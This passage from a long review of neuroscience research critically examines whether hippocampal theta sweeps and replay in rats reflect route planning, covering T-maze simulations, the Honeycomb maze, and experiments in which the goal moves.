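Nakano and colleagues tested Vollan's proposal by simulating a rat in a T-maze with a one-metre stem and half-metre arms. In the first half of each theta cycle, the position driving the place cells matched the rat's own. In the second half, it moved away in a straight line regardless of the maze's shape, alternating from cycle to cycle between 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right of the rat's head direction. Each place cell fired according to how close this position came to the centre of its field.

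With their settings, a sweep is about 40 centimetres long. When the simulated rat is 38 centimetres from the junction, a leftward sweep crosses the empty space beside the stem between about 15 and 35 centimetres from the rat, then ends inside the left arm, about 14 centimetres from the middle of the stem. If the rat is nearer the junction, the sweep ends in the empty space beyond the arm.

Nakano and colleagues then decoded the simulated spikes in the usual way, with a map of the places the rat had visited. The map left out the space beside the stem and beyond the arms, so the decoder returned the places on the track that best fitted the spikes. It decoded straight sweeps as paths that ran up the stem and turned into an arm, alternating between left and right on successive cycles. The result was the same when some place cells had fields outside the maze, and when several groups of grid cells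 with different spacings drove the place cells.

The simulation shows that left-right sweeps and an ordinary decoder are enough to produce alternating visits to the arms, but not that rats' sweeps work this way. *Firing rate adaptation affords place cell theta sweeps, phase precession, and procession* (Chu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) presents a rival model in which the sweeps follow the track itself. Place cells connect to each other according to the distance between their fields in the T-maze, and adaptation makes the activity run down each arm in turn. This model also produces the alternation without planning, but in it the decoder would be right about where the sweeps go.

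If sweeps follow the track, cells with fields in the arms should fire more and more as the rat nears the junction. If sweeps go straight, these cells should fire most a little earlier, before the sweeps start to overshoot. With the simulation's settings, a cell with its field 14 centimetres into the left arm would reach 20 Hz at the end of a leftward sweep when the rat was 38 centimetres away, but less than 1 Hz when the rat was at the junction.

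In real recordings, Nakano and colleagues found that firing peaked before the junction, as the straight-sweep account predicts. But the evidence is weak. It comes from 21 cells, and the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. They also chose the comparison point because firing was highest there, which makes a false positive more likely.

### Alternation where there is little to decide

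The recordings came from one of Vollan's rats, which ran in an M-shaped maze (a T-maze with an extra corner in each arm before the food). The data include 287 hippocampal cells and 681 cells from the entorhinal cortex and parasubiculum.

On 44 runs up the centre arm, Nakano and colleagues found the same alternation as Kay and colleagues. When they sorted the hippocampal cells that tended to skip every other theta cycle by spike timing alone, the cells fell into two groups, one with fields towards the top left of the maze and the other towards the top right. The entorhinal-area cells also fell into two groups, one preferring leftward directions and the other rightward. Each of these groups fired about 35 milliseconds, on average, before the hippocampal group for the same side.

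The order of firing is more certain than the size of the entorhinal cortex's lead over the hippocampus. When Nakano and colleagues included cells that skipped cycles less consistently, the lead shrank to 23 milliseconds for one pair of groups and 17 for the other, close to the 19 milliseconds in the open arena. Firing first also doesn't prove that the entorhinal cortex drives the hippocampal sweeps, because a third region could drive both, with a longer delay to the hippocampus.

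Nakano and colleagues then looked at parts of the task that should need less planning. On inbound runs from the left or right arm, the rule always required the rat to turn into the centre arm. Sweeps still alternated between the two arms ahead. When the rat was returning from the left arm, for example, they ran towards the centre arm on one cycle and the right arm on the next.

At the outer corners of the maze, the track continued in only one direction, so the rat had no choice of route. At the top-left corner, the linearised decoder showed ordinary forward sweeps down the left arm. But when Nakano and colleagues examined the cells' fields in two dimensions, they found that cells for the arm and cells for the corner fired on alternate cycles. As the rat approached, the corner lay to its right and the arm to its left. The pattern held at most corners, although in one condition fewer cells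 qualified and the fields of the two hippocampal groups did not differ significantly. The rat also poked its nose into the top-left corner on four of 20 runs, so it may not have treated the turn as completely fixed.

Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that one rat is too few to establish how general this is. Their rat had also mastered the task before the recording, whereas Kay and colleagues' rats were still learning. A rat that already knows the correct choice may have little to weigh up even at the junction, so sweeps could depend more on the choice in rats that are still learning. Nakano and colleagues also tested for alternation separately in each part of the maze, so there could still be a planning-related effect at the junction on top of an automatic rhythm.

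Kay and colleagues found one difference that seems to favour planning. In all three hippocampal subregions they compared, cells skipped cycles more when the rat was running towards the choice than when it was running back down the centre arm. But left-right sweeps could also explain this. Near the fork, leftward and rightward sweeps activate cells that represent different arms. On the way back, the only track ahead is the rest of the centre arm, so sweeps to both sides might activate the same cells on every cycle. Recordings that include places beside the track could help decide between these explanations.

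### What an inherited signal could still do

The findings undermine the argument that a rat must be considering both arms because its sweeps visit them in turn. A rat could have the same decoded sweeps if its entorhinal cortex simply alternated between left and right. The decoded visits to the arms would then come partly from the map, and the hippocampus might represent directions or nearby spaces without representing the arms as options.

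The rat may still use the sweeps. If a leftward sweep reliably activates cells with fields in the left arm, neurons elsewhere in the brain could learn to associate that firing with what the rat finds there. They could then compare the outcomes for the two sides, even though the alternation started as an automatic rhythm in the entorhinal cortex. Similarly, looking left and right can help a person choose, even if they do it out of habit.

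Some other brain areas have activity with the same timing. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that about half of the theta-modulated cells in the rat prefrontal cortex also fired on alternate theta cycles. This suggests that the prefrontal cortex might be one area that uses a left-right signal, but matching rhythms do not show that the signal affects the choice.

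Automatic alternation also cannot easily explain every theta sweep. Nakano and colleagues point to recordings in which sweeps represented distant places and changed with the rules and rewards of the task, which would be hard to produce with straight sweeps to either side. Yu and colleagues' goal-directed sweeps on the Honeycomb maze are another possible exception. Vollan and colleagues later found that entorhinal sweeps could point towards food, so the entorhinal cortex may itself have more than one mode. A sweep that originates there could therefore still depend on the rat's goals.

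The argument about left-right sweeps does not apply directly to replay, which occurs mostly when the theta rhythm is absent. But researchers often decode replay with the same kind of map, so they can also assign activity to a visited place when it represents somewhere else.

Nakano and colleagues propose using an F-shaped maze, with both choice arms on the right of the stem, to distinguish automatic alternation from a representation of the options. The rat would still choose between two arms, as in a T-maze, but neither would be on its left. If sweeps alternated between the two arms, a fixed left-right rhythm could not explain them, and the task would have to be influencing the sweeps somewhere in the brain.

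Nakano and colleagues suggest looking at how well the rats perform if the sweeps keep alternating between left and right instead. Rats that normally use the sweeps to choose should do worse than in a T-maze, or at least have to solve the task in another way. Rats that don't use them should do equally well, perhaps relying on "splitter cells", which fire at different rates on the stem depending on the rat's route. But worse performance would be hard to interpret, because two arms on the same side may be easier to confuse for reasons unrelated to sweeps.

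## Recordings in which future paths match the coming choice

The recordings most relevant to planning are those in which researchers compared a decoded path with what the rat did next. In the experiments below, researchers recorded the sequences without changing them, so the results can show at most that a decoded future path predicts a choice. But some of the designs rule out far more factors that could cause both the sequence and the choice.

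### Sweeps while a rat hesitates

A rat at a maze junction sometimes stops and turns its head towards one arm, then the other, before moving on. Psychologists in the 1930s called this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seemed to be trying out the arms without running down them.

Adam Johnson and David Redish described hippocampal activity during these pauses in *Neural ensembles in CA3 transiently encode paths forward of the animal at a decision point* (2007). They recorded in CA3, a region of the hippocampus that sends signals to CA1, where most of the other researchers in this section recorded. Their rats ran mazes built from T-junctions. As a rat paused at a junction, the decoded position moved down one arm and then the other. It went ahead of the rat more than behind it, so the firing probably did not reflect the path the rat had just taken. The voltage showed a strong theta rhythm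 and no ripples, so these were theta sweeps rather than replay.

Drieu and Zugaro describe similar activity in rats that had entered the wrong arm of a maze. Just before a rat turned back towards the junction, as if reconsidering, some cells fired outside their usual place fields.

The sweeps visited both arms and poorly predicted which one the rat would take. They occurred when the rats appeared to be deliberating, which made planning a natural interpretation, but uncertainty could cause both the hesitation and the sweeps. A rat that doesn't know where to go stops and looks each way. If sweeps fan out on either side of the head, as Vollan and colleagues found in the open arena, then turning the head towards the left arm will also point the sweeps into it.

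The later preprint *Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations* reports a closer match with the choice. When rats stood still during a working-memory task, their theta sequences tended to represent the place they would choose next. Ripples were rare during the task and tended to represent places the rats visited often. The theta sequences are better candidates for a plan than sweeps that visit both arms equally, but they might also occur when a rat has already chosen its next arm and is only waiting to set off.

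### Replay towards a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, thought earlier researchers had struggled to link sequences with behaviour because they had recorded too few place cells and their rats had not covered enough ground.

They therefore recorded between 103 and 250 cells at a time from four rats in an arena two metres square. The floor had 36 identical wells, one of which, the Home well, held chocolate milk on every other run. Once the rat had drunk there, the experimenters silently filled another well at random, and the rat had to search for it. After finding it, the rat could return Home for more. The rats took shorter and faster routes to the Home well than to the random ones, so they must have remembered where Home was and evidently couldn't detect the milk from a distance.

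The experimenters moved the Home well each day and used a different random well in each of the day's first 19 trials, so each of those trips Home had a combination of start and goal that was new to the rat.

Pfeiffer and Foster found 2,028 sequences during the rats' pauses that decoded as smooth paths, nearly all of them during ripples. The paths were between 40 centimetres and two metres long and lasted about a tenth of a second on average. When the rat was away from Home, they ended at the Home well more often than at any of the other 35 wells, including those where the rat had spent more time. They also followed the route the rat was about to take more closely than the one it had just taken. This was true even in the first 19 trials, so the sequences were not just copies of earlier runs.

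The rats sometimes went somewhere other than Home. Replay before these runs matched the route the rat then took, and it represented the Home well less than replay before trips Home did. The milk was at the same Home well all day, so a fixed memory of its location cannot explain the difference. This is close to the same-goal comparison described earlier, and it makes the experiment one of the strongest in favour of planning. Pfeiffer and Foster also found that replay matched the future route better than it matched the direction the rat was facing.

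An earlier decision, such as one to explore a far corner, could still explain the result. The P-values are as low as 10⁻³⁰, but the tests treat each sequence as independent even though they all come from four animals. Gillespie and colleagues (2021) later used a different task to argue that replay reflects specific past experiences rather than the next choice.

Pfeiffer and Foster were unsure how the rat would use a replayed path. They speculated that replay strengthens links between places along the route and their associated values or actions, and that place cells activate those links later, as the rat runs. If so, replay would guide the rat by changing what it has learned, and the rat would not need to follow the path at the moment it appears.

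### Replay and accuracy

Other researchers have asked whether replay differs before right and wrong choices. Singer, Carr and colleagues (2013), in *Hippocampal SWR Activity Predicts Correct Decisions during the Initial Learning*, recorded from five rats learning to alternate between the outer arms of a W-shaped track. They looked at ripples while the rat stood at the end of the centre arm, before it ran out and chose a side. To estimate how much replay there was, they counted how often pairs of place cells fired together during the same ripple.

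While the rats were learning, pairs fired together more often before correct choices than before errors. Of 778 pairs, 605 never fired together before an error, and only 27 never did so before a correct choice. Part of this gap arose because those sessions contained 140 correct trials and only 39 errors, which gave pairs fewer chances to fire together before an error. Singer and colleagues therefore trained a simple statistical model on equal numbers of correct trials and errors. The model used the proportion of pairs that fired together to predict whether the next choice would be correct, and it was right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

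Ten points above chance is a modest effect, and some of the same information was available without recording. Predicting the choice from the previous trial (which way the rat had gone and whether that was right) was 56% accurate. The rats chose correctly on 19 of 26 trials after an error but on only 25 of 62 after a correct choice.

The model predicted whether the rat would choose correctly, but not whether it would turn left or right. When Singer and colleagues decoded the ripples before correct choices, they found paths into both outer arms, with a small bias towards the correct arm that was significant in only one set of sessions. The amount of replay therefore helped predict accuracy, but the replayed paths indicated little about which arm the rat would choose. Singer and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus gives other brain areas options to evaluate, and that errors are more likely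 when it fails to do so.

A rat's attention to the task could also explain the link, since an attentive rat might both produce more replay and better remember which arm it visited last. Singer and colleagues found that time spent at the well, the number of ripples and head direction did not account for the difference, but none of these measures attention directly. The difference had mostly disappeared once the rats consistently chose correctly more than 85% of the time, so a trained rat apparently doesn't need extra replay before each correct choice.

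*Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch in the Content of Awake Hippocampal Replay* (Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry, 2017) explicitly addresses the role of engagement. Rats shuttled along a Z-shaped track for food. Just before a rat set off and just after it arrived, replay favoured cells that matched the current journey. During longer stops it showed no such preference. Rats also turned more accurately after task-related replay. These results fit the suggested switch from planning to consolidation. They also make engagement an obvious common cause of replay content and accuracy, since a distracted rat could replay other things and take a wrong turn without one leading to the other.

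### Preplay of an arm with food in it

In the experiments described so far, the rats already knew the environment. Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, looked for place-cell sequences through an area that four rats had seen but not yet entered. The rats ran up the stem of a T-maze and watched food arrive in one of two blocked arms. They then rested away from the maze. Later, the experimenters opened the arms and the rats explored them.

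In the rest-period recordings, the researchers found preplay of the arm where the rats had seen food, but not of the other arm. Unlike the rats in Dragoi and Tonegawa's studies, these rats had seen the place beforehand and had a reason to go there.

Reviewers of the paper objected to the phrase "desired paths", and the published title refers to "reward related sequences" instead. This is a fairer description. The experimenters varied where the rats saw food, and the sequences varied with it. They did not measure whether a rat wanted to follow a particular path, or whether a rat with more preplay was more likely to follow it.

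The common cause here is seeing the food, which could make the hippocampus form an early map of the arm and, separately, make the arm attractive to the rat. Another possibility, specific to preplay, is that the sight of food excites some cells during rest for reasons unrelated to the arm's layout. If those cells were the most likely to acquire place fields in the arm once the rat entered it, the sequences would match the path only because the map later formed from those cells.

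### How far ahead a sweep reaches

Some researchers have measured the length of sweeps instead of their direction. In *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, Wikenheiser and Redish (2015) measured how far ahead of the rat the decoded position went on each trip round a circular track with three feeders. At each feeder, the rat could wait for food or go on to the next, so trips between stops varied in length.

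Sweeps extended further ahead when the rat was heading to a distant feeder than when it was about to stop at a near one, and their length predicted where it would stop. When the rat arrived, the sweeps were about equally long wherever it had started from. This suggests their length depended on where the rat was going and not on how far it had come.

Running speed is a possible confound. Gupta, van der Meer and colleagues (2012), in *Segmentation of spatial experience by hippocampal theta sequences*, had already found longer sweeps at higher speeds, and a rat that intends to pass a feeder has no reason to slow down for it. Parra-Barrero and Cheng (2023), in *Learning to predict future locations with internally generated theta sequences*, connect sweep length with the speed at which animals typically run through a place. This may explain why sweeps are longer in the middle of a track than near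 a reward. It explains less well why they differ on the same stretch of track, unless the rat usually runs at a different speed on each kind of trip.

Even if speed explains none of the link between sweep length and destination, a rat that passes a feeder may have decided to do so well before reaching it, and that decision could determine both.

In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials in a spatial memory task* (Zheng and colleagues, 2021), rats also ran on a circular track, but they had to remember where on it they would find a reward. The sweeps became better organised as the rats learned the location, and they differed between correct and incorrect trials. Poor memory of the location might cause both weaker sweeps and stops in the wrong place.

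### The Honeycomb maze

On a track, a rat usually faces its goal and runs towards it, so a sweep towards the goal also points straight ahead. Yu and colleagues reanalysed recordings from five rats on the Honeycomb maze, which John O'Keefe and others designed to separate the two directions.

The maze consists of 61 hexagonal platforms that form a larger hexagon two metres wide. The experimenters can raise and lower each platform separately. A trial starts with the rat on one raised platform, and it has to reach an unmarked goal platform to get food. After about ten seconds, two neighbouring platforms rise, at least one of which is nearer the goal than the rat's own. The rat steps onto one of them, the others sink, and the next wait begins. The apparatus picks the pair almost at random, so the rat can rarely head straight for the goal. While it waits, it often turns round on the spot.

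Yu and colleagues decoded 137,651 sweeps. They measured how strongly the sweeps clustered around the direction of the goal with the mean resultant length:

R = (1/N) × √[(Σᵢ cos θᵢ)² + (Σᵢ sin θᵢ)²]

Here θᵢ is the angle between sweep i and the goal direction, and N is the number of sweeps. R is 1 if every sweep makes the same angle with the goal direction, and 0 if sweeps are spread evenly over all directions. If half the sweeps pointed 60 degrees to the left of the goal and half 60 degrees to the right, R would be 0.5. R measures clustering around any angle, but the average angle in these data was close to zero, so a high R means the sweeps pointed towards the goal.

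The sweeps clustered most strongly around the direction of the goal, less around the direction of movement and least around the direction of the head. When a rat was moving away from the goal, the decoded position often ran back past the rat towards the goal. In four rats that learned a second goal location, the sweeps then pointed more towards the new goal than the old one. In 537 replay events at least half a metre from the goal, the decoded paths also tended to run towards it, although the rats had not been able to take such direct routes on the maze.

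### Whether the map could produce these sweeps

Nakano and colleagues showed that a decoder confined to a T-shaped track can decode a straight sweep through empty space as a path down an arm. This problem mostly does not apply to the Honeycomb maze. The rats had stood on platforms all over a two-dimensional surface, which the decoder divided into squares of about five centimetres. A sweep that veers to one side of the rat usually lands on another part of the maze, and the decoder can output that location. The decoder also treated each short time window separately, without assuming that the decoded position changes smoothly.

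A fixed left-right rhythm would not explain the result either. Sweeps that alternate left and right of the rat's head direction should average out to that direction, but it was the direction the sweeps followed least.

The map still ends at the edge of the maze, so if a rat on an outer platform produces a sweep over the edge, the decoder has to place it somewhere inside. All the other platforms, including the goal, are on the inner side, so this could tilt decoded sweeps slightly towards the goal even without a goal signal. However, when the experimenters changed the goal, the edge stayed in the same place and the sweeps shifted towards the new goal. An edge effect may add to the alignment, but it can't account for all of it.

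Yu and colleagues found further support in another open space, using 85,210 sweeps from the four rats that Pfeiffer and Foster had recorded. They measured alignment as the cosine of the angle between the sweep and the goal, which is 1 for a sweep straight at the goal and averages 0 for sweeps in random directions. The average was about 0.07 while the rats searched for a random well and about 0.16 while they returned Home. Both kinds of run took place in the same arena, so the arena and its edges can't explain the increase. But the alignment was weak even on Home runs, where the average was what one would get if 16% of sweeps pointed straight at the goal and the rest pointed in random directions.

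The size of this effect may help explain why others have missed it. Pfeiffer (2022), in *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples*, followed rats as they learned a goal in an open arena, and found that ripples soon represented the goal but theta sequences did not. The decoded position did move faster within each theta cycle as the rats learned, which correlated with better navigation to the goal well. But during learning it moved even faster when the rats were searching at random than when heading for the goal, which would be unexpected if theta sequences were mainly for planning the route there.

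### Before a right or a wrong step

To link the sweeps to choices, Yu and colleagues examined the last five seconds of each wait on the Honeycomb maze, before the two new platforms rose. They compared 24,200 sweeps that came before correct steps (onto the platform nearer the goal) with 7,938 that came before incorrect ones. They left out choices between platforms equally far from the goal.

The rats made more errors far from the goal, but their sweeps pointed towards it more consistently there, perhaps because a distant platform takes up a narrower angle. After statistically removing the effect of distance, Yu and colleagues found that sweeps clustered more tightly around the goal direction before correct steps than before errors. Sweep length did not differ between the two.

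A test across the five rats gave a P-value of 0.031. The test was one-sided, meaning it considered only whether alignment was stronger before correct steps. A two-sided test would double the value to about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Equalising the numbers of correct and incorrect trials at each distance gave a one-sided value of 0.014, which would stay below the threshold if doubled. An analysis of individual sweeps also showed stronger alignment before correct steps. The difference is probably real, but data from five rats give only a rough estimate of its size.

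The goal stayed in the same place throughout each session, so its location cannot explain the difference. Something else must have varied from one wait to the next, perhaps the sweeps themselves or the rat's sense of direction. If a rat turns around several times on its platform and loses its bearings, its sweeps will scatter and it will be more likely to step the wrong way. Steadying the sweeps alone would not help if the rest of its brain were equally disoriented.

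Yu and colleagues found no significant differences in behaviour between the waits before correct and incorrect steps. This makes restlessness or poor motivation a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a lapse of memory or attention that didn't show in the rat's behaviour.

Alignment was stronger in the second half of the trials than in the first, but the rats' choices did not become significantly more accurate, perhaps because the rats were already performing well and had little room to improve.

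### Pointing at the goal without predicting the step

Yu and colleagues compared the direction of each sweep with the direction the rat moved next, at a range of time lags, and found no more correlation than in shuffled data. The same was true of head direction.

They count this as evidence for planning, because it shows that the sweeps are not just commands for the next movement reaching the hippocampus. This is reasonable, and it also rules out one version of the earlier-decision explanation, because the rat doesn't know during the wait which platforms will rise and so cannot already have chosen between them.

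But it also means that the rat could not have been using the sweeps to compare the options. At most, the sweeps could have kept the goal's direction available for when the platforms appeared. Suppose the goal is due north, and the two platforms that rise lie 60 degrees west of north and 120 degrees east of north. A rat that remembers the goal's direction should take the western one, even though that step is 60 degrees away from the direction of its sweeps. Sweeps could therefore guide many choices and still correlate poorly with the steps that follow.

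The design allows a more specific test of whether the rat uses the sweeps as a compass. If it does, then on waits when the sweeps leaned too far east, the rat should be more likely to choose the more easterly of the two platforms, even when it is the wrong one. A general lapse of attention would make errors more common without making them lean the same way as the sweeps. However, a match would not show that the sweeps guide the choice, because an internal sense of direction that had drifted east could shift both the sweeps and the choices.

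Yu and colleagues conclude that theta sweeps are "neural substrates for online goal-directed planning", although elsewhere in the paper they call them a potential substrate. The recordings support the claims that sweeps contain the direction of the goal and that their alignment with it modestly predicts a correct step. They do not establish the stronger conclusion, because the experimenters moved the goal and chose the platforms but did not manipulate the sweeps. Yu and colleagues themselves say that interventions could test what role the sweeps have in planning.

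Yu and colleagues' computer model adds to the earlier model by Ji and colleagues an input that pushes the direction cells towards the goal. It reproduces goal-directed sweeps, along with several details of the recordings. But the simulated rat wanders at random and turns on the spot, and its sweeps have no effect on where it goes. Sweeps towards a goal therefore need only a goal signal from elsewhere in the brain. Yu and colleagues suggest the retrosplenial cortex, which represents important locations, or the medial prefrontal cortex as possible sources. If the source also influenced the rat's steps by a route that bypassed the hippocampus, it would be a common cause of the sweeps and the steps.

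### Goals and attention

Goal-directed sweeps may be one case of something more general. *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026) reports on the Honeycomb study and two others from the same summer. In one of the other two, Edvard Moser and his colleagues recorded from the entorhinal cortex and parasubiculum while rats chased food dangling from a string. The sweeps stopped covering a wide angle on both sides and pointed at the food, even when the rat couldn't reach it. When a rat lost track of the food, its sweeps turned towards it before the rat did. Moser is tempted to call this attention, but notes that one would also have to show that the rat was ignoring other things.

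In the other study, Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz and his colleagues recorded from CA1 as rats either searched for water at random or learned three water locations. During random search, sweeps alternated between left and right. When the rats had goals, the alternation continued, with sweeps towards the goals mixed in. This is consistent with the idea that the hippocampus has an automatic rhythm that goals can partly override. The mixture may be another reason why sweeps align only weakly with a goal on average.

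Neil Burgess, who worked on the Honeycomb study, told Mesa that sweeps go wherever the rat is thinking about going. He had suggested in *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* that sweeps may explain how the brain encodes a goal as well as the animal's own position, one of the oldest puzzles about hippocampal navigation. Fernandez-Ruiz thinks sweeps simulate possible journeys, and Redish regards planning as the current theory for the goal-directed ones.

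Mesa writes that the long debate over sweeps may now be over, since sweeps can both scan the surroundings and point at goals. This may settle what sweeps represent, but attention could plausibly cause both the sweeps and the choices in the Honeycomb result. A rat attending to the remembered goal should have sweeps that point towards it and should also be more likely to pick the right platform.

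## Tasks that separate the coming choice from past reward

When a rat runs to the same feeder all day, its next destination is also the place that has fed it most often. If replay shows that feeder just before the rat sets off, the rat may be planning the trip, or its hippocampus may tend to replay places where the rat has often found food, whether or not it is about to go there.

Suppose the food is always in the left arm of a T-maze, and a trained rat turns left on 95 of 100 runs. If past reward alone made every replay lead into the left arm, replay would match the next turn 95% of the time without affecting it. Only the five right turns could distinguish replay of the coming choice from replay of the rewarded arm, and five runs are too few to show much.

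Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, argue that nearly all earlier tasks had this weakness because rats ran repeatedly to a few fixed reward sites. Experiments that favoured planning also tended to leave out places that were distant, unavailable or unattractive, so nobody could tell how often rats would have replayed those. Experiments that favoured memory mostly used simple mazes with few routes, which a rat might run well without planning.

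### A goal that moves without warning

Gillespie and colleagues trained four rats on a maze with eight arms leading off a central box. Each trial starts at a home port in the box, where the rat gets a little sweetened milk. One of two central ports then lights up at random, and the rat has to keep its nose there for 2 to 20 seconds. After a tone and another small reward, the ports at the ends of all eight arms light up and the rat can visit one. Only the goal arm gives a reward, which is three times as much milk as the ports in the box give.

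In the search phase, the rat tries different arms until it finds the goal. In the repeat phase, it keeps returning to that arm for more milk. After 4 to 15 rewards there, the goal moves to another arm. Nothing signals the change, so the rat discovers it only by reaching the old goal and finding no milk. It then searches again, repeating this cycle several times in a session of 60 to 90 minutes.

The waits in the box give the rat plenty of time for replay before it chooses. The two central ports lie on different routes to the arms, so the rat can't learn one sequence of movements and repeat it. Because the goal keeps moving, the arm the rat just visited, the one it will visit next and the previous goal are often three different places.

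The rats trained for about three weeks before the researchers implanted electrodes in CA1. By the time of the recordings, the rats knew the maze and the rules, and had found milk in every arm many times. The experiment therefore tests what replay does in rats that have mastered a task but regularly have to find a new goal.

The decoder's map had nine segments, the box and the eight arms. The decoder estimated position every two milliseconds, using a state-space model that allowed the position either to move smoothly or to jump. About 95% of ripples decoded as smooth, far more than in most earlier work, so some of the smoothness may have come from the model. Gillespie and colleagues decoded the data again in 20-millisecond windows with no assumption about movement to check this, and their main results did not change. In each rat, between 35% and 47% of the ripples represented a segment other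 than the one the rat was in. The comparisons with choice use the events that represented an arm while the rat was still in the box.

### What the rats replayed before choosing

If replay were random, each arm would account for 12.5% of these events. On search trials, the previous goal accounted for about 20%, although the rat was not about to go there and had not been there on the last trial. Only two of the four rats replayed the arm they were about to visit more often than chance, and only slightly. All four replayed the arm they had just visited much less often than chance.

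These percentages come from trials on which the three arms were different. To use every trial, Gillespie and colleagues fitted a Poisson regression, which models how often an event occurs. In simplified form:

log λ = β₀ + β₁ × past + β₂ × future + β₃ × goal + β₄ × previous goal

Here λ is the expected number of replays of an arm on one trial, and β₀ sets the rat's baseline rate. Each of the four labels is 1 if it applies to that arm and 0 if it doesn't. Because the equation adds up logarithms, each label that applies multiplies the rate. If β₄ is 0.69, for example, being the previous goal doubles the rate, since e^0.69 is about 2.

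The fitted increase for the previous goal was about twofold. This agrees with the simpler count, because an arm replayed twice as often as each of seven others would account for two ninths of the events, or 22%. The increase for the coming arm during search was small, and it was significant in three of the four rats.

Replay also favoured arms the rat had not visited recently. Among arms that had never been the goal in that session, rats replayed those they hadn't visited in the last five trials more than those they had visited in the last one or two. This may explain part of the small increase for the coming arm, because a searching rat mostly tries a different arm each time and so tends to choose one it has neglected. Replay and choice could both favour neglected arms without either affecting the other.

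The repeat phase should suit the planning account better, because the rat now knows where it is going. On most of these trials, the arm it was about to visit was also the current goal and the arm it had just left. But replay of that arm rose only slightly and inconsistently, and rats still replayed the previous goal arm most.

Replay of the current goal increased as the rat collected more milk there, but the increase was not consistent in trials before the fifth reward, only in later ones. The rats already returned reliably to the goal after finding it once, so their behaviour changed well before their replay did. The number of past rewards explained only 1% to 3% of the trial-to-trial variation in replay of the goal.

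### Whether choices followed the replay

Averaging across trials can hide a link between replay and choice on individual trials. For example, rats may seldom replay the arm they are about to visit, but choose better when they do.

On average, the rats replayed the arm they were about to choose less than once per trial. Even at an average of one per trial, independent replays would leave about 37% of trials with none, so the rats must often have chosen an arm without first replaying it. If they were using replay to compare options, the comparison often left out the arm they chose.

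Errors in the repeat phase offer a closer test, since the rat had found milk at the goal but went elsewhere. If it needed to replay the goal to return there, it should have replayed the goal less before errors than before correct choices. Three rats replayed the goal about equally before both, and the fourth replayed it more before errors. Replay of the arm the rat was about to visit did not differ in two rats and was greater before errors in the other two.

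Before errors, the rats replayed distant places of every kind more often. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that the rats were in a different state on those trials, perhaps uncertain or disengaged. That state would have caused both the extra replay and the mistakes, which shows why researchers need to look at the content of replay as well as the amount.

Gillespie and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell correct trials from errors using the number of replays of the coming arm, the current goal, or all four labelled arms. They used equal numbers of correct and error trials and tested the classifier on trials it hadn't seen. It performed at or very near chance. Singer and colleagues' model had reached 60% accuracy in rats that were still learning.

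Perhaps only some replays matter and the rest obscure their effect. The researchers therefore looked separately at replays that ran outwards from the box and at the last replay before each choice. Neither predicted the choice any better.

The experiment used four rats, so it can't exclude a small effect, but it is strong evidence against the idea that a rat usually replays its next route and then follows it.

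### Another reading of earlier results

Gillespie and colleagues use these findings to reinterpret the experiments in which replay did match the coming route. In Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, for instance, the rat had repeatedly found food at the Home well that day. Replay could also have matched the coming route better than the route just taken because replay avoids wherever the rat has just been. Their reinterpretation is less convincing for the runs to other places, where replay shifted away from Home and towards wherever the rat went next.

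Xu and colleagues (2019) found that replay favoured the coming arm before correct choices but not before errors, which looks like evidence that rats need the replay to choose correctly. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the errors seem to have occurred mainly early in each day's learning, when the rats had not yet received much reward at the correct arms. Replay of those arms may therefore not have had time to build up. Separating the two explanations would require comparing correct trials and errors after equal numbers of rewards.

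In alternation tasks, rats replay both arms, which both have a history of reward. A rat has no history in an arm it has seen but never entered, so preplay of that arm needs a different explanation. Gillespie and colleagues treat "never visited" as an extreme case of "not recently visited", and suggest that replay may be the only way for the rat to form a memory of such a place. This ingenious suggestion stretches the idea that replay maintains memories to include forming them.

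### Replaying the option the rat rejects

A defender of the planning account can reply that replay need not match the choice. A person deciding between two restaurants thinks about both, and may think longest about the one they turn down. Two experiments support this reply.

Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer (2019) let four rats choose between food in the left arm of a T-maze and water in the right. The rats were hungry on some days and thirsty on others. Hungry rats mostly went left for food, but their replay was biased towards the water arm, and thirsty rats showed the opposite pattern. In 13 of the 15 changes between hunger and thirst, replay before the day's session shifted in the opposite direction from behaviour.

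Gillespie and colleagues explain the result, like their own, by noting that the less popular arm had reliably provided a reward in the past and that the rat hadn't visited it lately. But replay already favored that arm before the rat had made any choices that day. Neglect can't explain the bias at that point, because the rats switched between hunger and thirst from one session to the next and had mostly visited that arm in the session before.

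The data did not show a stronger replay bias in rats that had strongly favoured one arm the day before, as would be expected if the bias were a delayed effect of the previous day's visits. The replay bias before a session did predict how strongly the rat would favour the opposite arm during that session. The two could have a common cause, with hunger moving the rat towards food and its replay towards water. The rat might also be considering the arm it is going to reject, although Gillespie and colleagues note that replay in this experiment did not predict individual choices.

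In the other experiment, *Hippocampal awake replay in fear memory retrieval*, Wu, Haggerty and colleagues (2017) used shocks to train rats to avoid one end of a track. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, which reproduces the experiment in a computer model, describes the procedure. One half of the track was dark and the other bright. The rats explored it freely, then received two mild foot shocks when they entered a shock zone. When returned to the track, the rats tended to stay in the bright half. At the boundary with the dark half, forward replay ran from their position into the shock zone.

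An intention to take the path toward the shock could hardly explain why a rat replayed it. The replay might have prompted the rat to turn back, or the memory of the shock might have caused both the replay and the retreat.

The replay might not require a memory of the shock. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning* describes a simulated animal whose replay depends on where it has been and how places connect. The real rats had spent much of their time in the dark half before the shock, so the researchers gave the simulated animal a similar history. Its replay then entered the shock zone because it knew the area well, and the replay helped it learn to stay away. In the model, replay changes later behaviour through learning, without the animal having to deliberate about entering the zone.

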